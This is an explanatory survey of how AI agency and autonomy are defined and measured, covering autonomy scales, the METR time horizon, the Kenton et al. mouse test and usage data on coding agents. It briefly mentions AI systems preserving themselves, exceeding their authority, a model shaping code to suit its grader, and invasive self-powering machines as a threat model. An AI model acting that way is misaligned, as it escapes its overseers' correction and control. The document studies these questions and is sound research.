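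Chella doubts that an agent without a body can be seriously autonomous, and gives Ecobot, a robot that searches for insects and converts them into energy, as an example of physical autonomy. Chella also notes that nobody has evidence that an agent living only in a virtual world would ever be really autonomous, though this lack of evidence doesn't disprove the possibility. Chella concedes that every program runs on a physical device, and that insects have superb bodies but, in Chella's view, no cognitive abilities, which makes them poor candidates for autonomy.

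Chella proposes that an autonomous agent should be able to change its internal structure, and possibly its shape, through its past interactions with its environment. Since the change of shape is optional, a program that reorganised itself through long experience might qualify, despite the requirement that an agent have a body.

Franklin had already argued in 1997 that software with no physical body can be intelligent if it is embodied in a looser sense. It must be coupled to its environment so that it senses what matters to its needs and can act to meet them. Sumpy does this in a file system, and Virtual Mattie in a world made up entirely of incoming email. A payroll program does not qualify, because Franklin regards it as an instrument, like a hammer, and says the user is the one who acts. Franklin and the stricter theorists both draw on the biologist Francisco Varela, but they disagree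 about needs. Virtual Mattie needs to send announcements only because somebody gave it that drive, and it would suffer no harm if it sent none.

Much of this dispute is about what "autonomy" means. *Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents* replies to an earlier article that denied genuine autonomy to artificial systems. It calls that denial sound but says it simply follows from the definitions adopted. This criticism applies fairly well to the claim that no present program is autonomous, but less well to the claim that self-maintaining systems behave differently from others, which people could investigate whatever they called those systems.

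Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, treats that claim as a practical matter, arguing that machines able to seek energy and reproduce could become invasive and unpredictable well before they became superintelligent. The paper recommends standards that forbid AI systems to harvest energy directly from the environment. Such a standard would ban something like Ecobot, Chella's model of physical autonomy. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, welcome the attention to agency and start from the position that organisms are agents because they can generate action.

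On this view, a coding agent that works unattended for a day is no more autonomous than a clock, because other people maintain its power and hardware. By the same standard, a small robot that supplied its own power and repaired itself would be an advance.

| Characteristic | Robots | Animated characters | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The physical world | A simulated world and its audience | Files, networks, messages and users |
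| Perception | Noisy sensors | Exact if the designer allows it, often limited on purpose | Exact but partial, and soon out of date |
| Reactivity | In time to avoid physical harm | In time to seem alive | Before the event or deadline passes |
| Autonomy | Often means moving, powering and steering itself | Choosing its own behaviour, perhaps under direction | Working out how to carry out a user's goal |
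| Initiative | Useful, but people may not welcome it | The appearance may matter more than the mechanism | Must produce a real result |
| Goals | From built-in drives or an operator | From drives that suit the personality | From a user or built-in drives |
| Learning | About its surroundings and its own body | In keeping with its personality | About commands, files and its user's habits |
| Self-maintenance | Partial, as in Ecobot | Only simulated | Absent, unless one accepts Franklin's looser sense of embodiment |

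## How can one tell whether a system has these characteristics, and how much?

Being able to describe a system as an agent is weak evidence that it has goals, initiative or autonomy, because people can describe almost anything that way. They say that a thermostat wants the room warm, that a car refuses to start, or that a chess program is worried about its queen. Better evidence comes from changing the system's circumstances and watching what it does, or from recording how much help it needs.

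### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs, desires and good sense to it. Predicting behaviour this way is called taking the intentional stance. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of explaining that Janine took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain. People can understand this explanation without knowing anything about Janine's brain.

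John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked in 1978 when people may say that a machine has a belief. He considered it legitimate if the statement conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it. He thought such statements were most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure people do not fully know.

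The computer scientist Yoav Shoham used a light switch to show that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires can be coherent and accurate without being useful. One can say the switch believes that somebody wants the current on, and this always gives the right prediction. But Shoham remarks that "it does not buy us anything", because people already have a simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance, which means describing it in terms of beliefs and desires.

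By that definition, whether something is an agent depends on how much the person describing it knows. An employee may find "the assistant thinks I'm on holiday" the simplest explanation for an unanswered message, while the engineer who wrote the assistant knows that a rule checks the calendar. Wooldridge and Jennings reply that a mechanical explanation can be impractical even for someone with complete technical knowledge, and give the example of explaining why a menu appears when a user clicks on an icon. But by that reasoning a menu would count as an agent, and few people would call it one.

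Language models pass the test easily, because even their developers have no short mechanical explanation of why a model chose one action over another. Passing it is therefore little evidence of which of the characteristics they have.

### Ten signs of autonomy

Covrigaru and Lindsay accept that autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder" and ask what makes a beholder see it. They answer with ten signs, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. A goal-directed system will seem more autonomous the more it fits these descriptions:

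1. It selects which of its top-level goals to work on.
2. It exists for a long time compared with the time it needs to achieve a goal.
3. It is robust enough to survive in a changing environment.
4. Some of its goals are homeostatic, so it has to keep them satisfied.
5. It always has some goal that it has not yet achieved.
6. It treats what reaches it from the environment as information, whereas a rock is merely pushed.
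7. It responds in varied and complex ways, including fluid, adaptive movement.
8. It attends to some stimuli and ignores others.
9. No outside agent has to control its actions and decisions fully.
10. It needs no more programming once it has started.

A system can lack some of these signs and still seem autonomous. A completely paralysed person who could communicate by telepathy would seem autonomous without moving. Parents regard their babies as autonomous even though the babies would not survive long without help.

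The seventh sign is the least convincing. Covrigaru and Lindsay suggest that a chess robot that deftly swapped two pieces in one hand would impress sceptics more than one that used jerky pulleys. They are probably right about the sceptics, but graceful movement doesn't mean that the robot makes more decisions. Makers of animated characters rely on this effect. The list also has no weights or passing score, so two people could agree about every sign and still disagree about how autonomous the system is.

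### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed an experimental test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to make a profit would change it if the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so the rock is not an agent.

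Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy. It goes where it meant to with probability p, which is 0.75, and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q, which is 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by sliding left when the cheese is on the left:

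chance of cheese when heading right = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

The chance when heading left is the remaining 0.30, so the mouse should head right. The experimenter can now change the ice, the cheese or both:

| Chance of going the intended way (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Cheese if heading right | Cheese if heading left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
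| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that can learn from repeated trials will change direction as the table predicts. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would behave identically in the first row and get the cheese equally often, so observation could not tell the two apart there. Once the cheese moves, the clockwork mouse would keep heading right and its success rate would fall to 30%.

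The method can also separate what a system wants from what it uses to get it. The real mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter breaks that connection, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. Højmark and colleagues used similar reasoning when they changed what a model believed its grader and its users preferred and checked whether the code it wrote changed.

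The test depends less on the observer than the intentional stance does, but someone still has to decide what counts as part of the system. If a technician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Likewise, a program that learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning and then stopped learning fails alone but passes when its training process is included. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

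Researchers also have to choose the variables. If a model of the mouse left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its goal. If a person and a robot share the same goal, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent. These problems limit the procedure more than the idea behind it. Still, because of them, two researchers who choose different boundaries or variables can both run the experiment correctly and get different answers.

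In a later essay, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn the test into a matter of degree by asking how quickly a system adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change. Their other dimensions include how many options the system has, how much its actions affect, how consistently it pursues a goal, and whether it tries to preserve itself. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is more consistent than people and has far fewer options. A language model with fixed weights can still adapt, because it can learn some things from its prompt, but experiments in changing environments, where models kept retrying a blocked route, suggest that it often fails to.

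### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long used graded scales to decide how much a machine may do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels range from the person doing everything to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. At levels in between, the computer might suggest one action, carry it out if the person approves, or allow the person a limited time to veto it.

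Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in 2000. They divided a machine's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed each part its own level of automation. A medical monitor might gather and analyse readings by itself but leave every decision to a nurse. The levels engineers use for self-driving cars belong to the same tradition.

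*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role. In the paper's example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The paper keeps the model, tools and request the same at every level to show that the developer can choose the level separately from what the model can do.

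| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work. The agent suggests search terms and writes summaries on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They edit a plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks which areas to explore. The user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. |
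| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for such things as passwords and approval of the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and switch it off, but nothing more. |

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

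They also propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting its proposals and then with progressively more advice. The agent's level is the one at which it finally succeeds. This fits their own definition rather poorly, because the procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability as well as its design. A weak agent designed to run without ever asking a user for anything would fail alone and so get a low level.

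Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score four dimensions separately, from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so a small effect on the physical world can rank as high as a larger effect in a simulation. Goal complexity rises from a single simple goal to many subgoals that the agent has to balance, and at the top to goals it makes for itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They apply the scales to four systems:

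| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the most autonomy but can do fewer kinds of thing than either language model, and a single score would hide that difference. The autonomy scale is hard to apply to simple devices because its levels depend on how many tasks a system performs. Level 1 is for a system that conducts a single automated task, and level 5 is for one that performs all tasks without oversight. A thermostat performs its only task without oversight, so it could fit either level.

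These scales measure different things. Suppose the mail assistant drafts a reply, shows it to the employee, and sends it after ten minutes unless the employee objects. Sheridan's scale has a level for this arrangement. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that a scale from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, does too, and calls it "human-on-the-loop". Feng and colleagues' scale has no obvious place for it, since the employee does not have to approve the reply but can do more than watch. Placing the assistant on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would require knowing how many of its other tasks work the same way.

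Lassiter and Bent describe a scale that grades initiative directly, which Chiappetta and Mahari devised as part of a test of intention based on American case law and philosophy. A system scores 0 if it acts only when prompted, 2 if it starts simple subplans or asks for clarification by itself, 3 if it independently launches plans with several steps, and 4 if it sustains "self-directed agency across contexts". A coding agent meets the description of level 3 whenever somebody asks it to fix a fault, so the scale partly measures planning.

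Lassiter and Bent also include a measure of learning, the "adaptability delta", which is a system's score on a task after it has seen a few examples minus its score without any. It shows what the system learns within a session, but not what it retains afterwards.

### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known measurement of AI agents is the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, its horizon is two hours, even if it finishes each one in ten minutes.

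METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In a November report, METR said that models were quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

Long tasks are difficult to measure. By January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the plausible range was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the previous set of tasks.

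A long horizon is good evidence that a model could work unattended, but not that it takes initiative. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and a difficult task may require no initiative. A payroll program can calculate 5,000 people's wages in a few seconds, a task that might take a clerk with a pencil several weeks. Scored on that task alone, the program would have a horizon of several hundred hours, yet it does nothing until somebody starts it.

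Much initiative, however, takes little time. An assistant that notices two clashing appointments and mentions the conflict has done something a person could do in a minute. METR's tasks cannot test this ability because they come with a stated goal. They also do not measure how often an agent would stop to ask, or whether it would exceed its authority, if a person were there to answer and its mistakes had consequences.

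### How much independence do people allow?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with the company's models. It treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction, which depends on how the model, the user and the product work together. The same model may therefore have a good deal of autonomy with one user and little with another.

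The researchers measured the length of turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models cannot fully explain the increase. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it harder work.

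METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time was nearly five hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is human working time and the other is the agent's running time, which also gets shorter when a model gets faster. Anthropic still concludes from its results as a whole that users allow models less independence than the models could handle.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had apparently stopped checking every step and were watching for trouble instead. Counting only approvals would make this look like a loss of oversight, and counting only interruptions like a loss of trust.

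The agent also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have been asking at the right moments.

For other companies' agents, the researchers could see only individual uses of tools, not whole sessions. They had Claude rate nearly a million tool uses from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A very short job can therefore involve more independence than a dangerous one that a person directs closely. The ratings are rough comparisons made without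 information about how each customer's system worked, and the researchers suspect that many of the riskiest actions were tests.

### Do language-model agents meet the 1995 criteria?

Surveys of language-model agents often say that these agents have the characteristics. Xi and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, go through Wooldridge and Jennings's four properties and find that language models suit them all, because the models can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, respond to new input, plan towards a goal, and communicate with people and other agents in ordinary language.

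Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together or compete, are more doubtful. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), La Malfa and colleagues argue that many systems built from several language models are described in the field's terms but lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. Luck and Wooldridge, who helped write the classic definitions, co-wrote the paper.

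The two sides are partly judging different things. The surveys consider what a language model can do, while the critics consider what the surrounding program lets it do. In a fixed workflow where one copy of a model writes a draft and another criticises it, either copy could refuse a request or propose a better plan if the program gave it the chance. But the program controls when each copy runs, so the system as a whole does not meet the autonomy condition, even though the model in it might.

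A coding agent that chooses its own steps has a much better claim to these characteristics. It easily meets the conditions for autonomy and social ability. Its reactivity is weaker, because the condition requires a timely response, and even the best model in Tang and colleagues' tests failed more often than not when the clock kept running. It is pro-active if that only requires planning its own way to a requested goal, but usually not if it has to recognise an opportunity that nobody mentioned, since it works on one request at a time.

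Some newer scales add to the confusion by reserving the word "agent" for something stronger. On a scale by Morris and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, an AI system is first a tool, then a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and becomes an agent only at the top level, when it is fully autonomous. A system can therefore meet all four criteria from 1995 without being an agent on that scale.

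### Five systems compared

The table scores five systems on each characteristic: 0 if the system lacks it, 1 if it has it weakly or in part, and 2 if it clearly has it. The payroll program runs when a clerk starts it, and the chess program searches for moves using fixed rules. The coding agent takes one task at a time and remembers nothing between tasks. The always-on assistant reads its user's mail and calendar day and night, keeps notes, and may act unasked within limits the user has set. The scores are judgements, and the reasons for them matter more than the numbers.

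| Characteristic | Payroll program | Thermostat | Chess program | Coding agent | Always-on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1: reads its input once | 2: keeps measuring the temperature | 1: receives only its opponent's moves | 2: opens files and reads test results | 2: reads messages as they arrive |
| Autonomy | 1: runs unattended, but only when called | 1: runs for years, but cannot do otherwise | 1: chooses moves, but not whether to play | 2: chooses its steps and may refuse | 2: also decides when to act |
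| Reactivity | 0: ignores changes during a run | 2: responds fast enough for a room | 2: answers every move in time | 1: responds to errors, but may miss outside changes | 1: notices new mail, but may be slow or keep to an old plan |
| Initiative | 0: does only what its caller started | 0: only responds | 1: plans towards a win, but never starts anything else | 1: takes unrequested steps towards a requested goal | 2: offers help that nobody requested |
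| Social ability | 0: prints payslips | 0: none | 0: exchanges moves only | 2: discusses the task in ordinary language | 2: deals with its user and other people |
| Choice among top-level goals | 0: has one | 0: has one | 0: can only try to win | 1: weighs the task against standing instructions | 2: weighs many requests and standing instructions |
| Goal generation | 0: none | 0: none | 0: forms only subgoals | 0: forms mostly subgoals | 1: forms new goals, but to serve its user's wishes |
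| Learning | 0: stores totals, but works the same way | 0: none | 0: plays the next game the same way | 1: learns within a task, then forgets | 2: keeps notes on its user's habits |
| Adapting when its actions have new effects | 0: prints the same payslips regardless | 0: would keep switching on a heater that cools | 0: keeps to the old rules until somebody edits them | 1: can adapt if it reads about the change, but often does not | 1: the same, with more time to find out |

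A score for reactivity describes a system in a particular environment, as Franklin and Graesser said of agents in general. The thermostat scores higher than the coding agent because a room changes slowly and only its temperature matters to the thermostat. In a codebase, the thermostat would score zero. The chess program also gets full marks for reactivity because only its opponent can change the board.

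Each definition uses the rows differently, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. Wooldridge and Jennings require autonomy, reactivity, initiative and social ability together, so a 0 in any of those rows rules out a system, and this excludes the first three. Luck and d'Inverno would look only at goal generation, and would ask whether the assistant's new goals come from its own motivations. Covrigaru and Lindsay would start with the choice among top-level goals, where the assistant does best.

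Some of the scores would also change with the settings. If the user chose to approve every command, the coding agent's autonomy score would drop to 1, although its model and time horizon would be the same.
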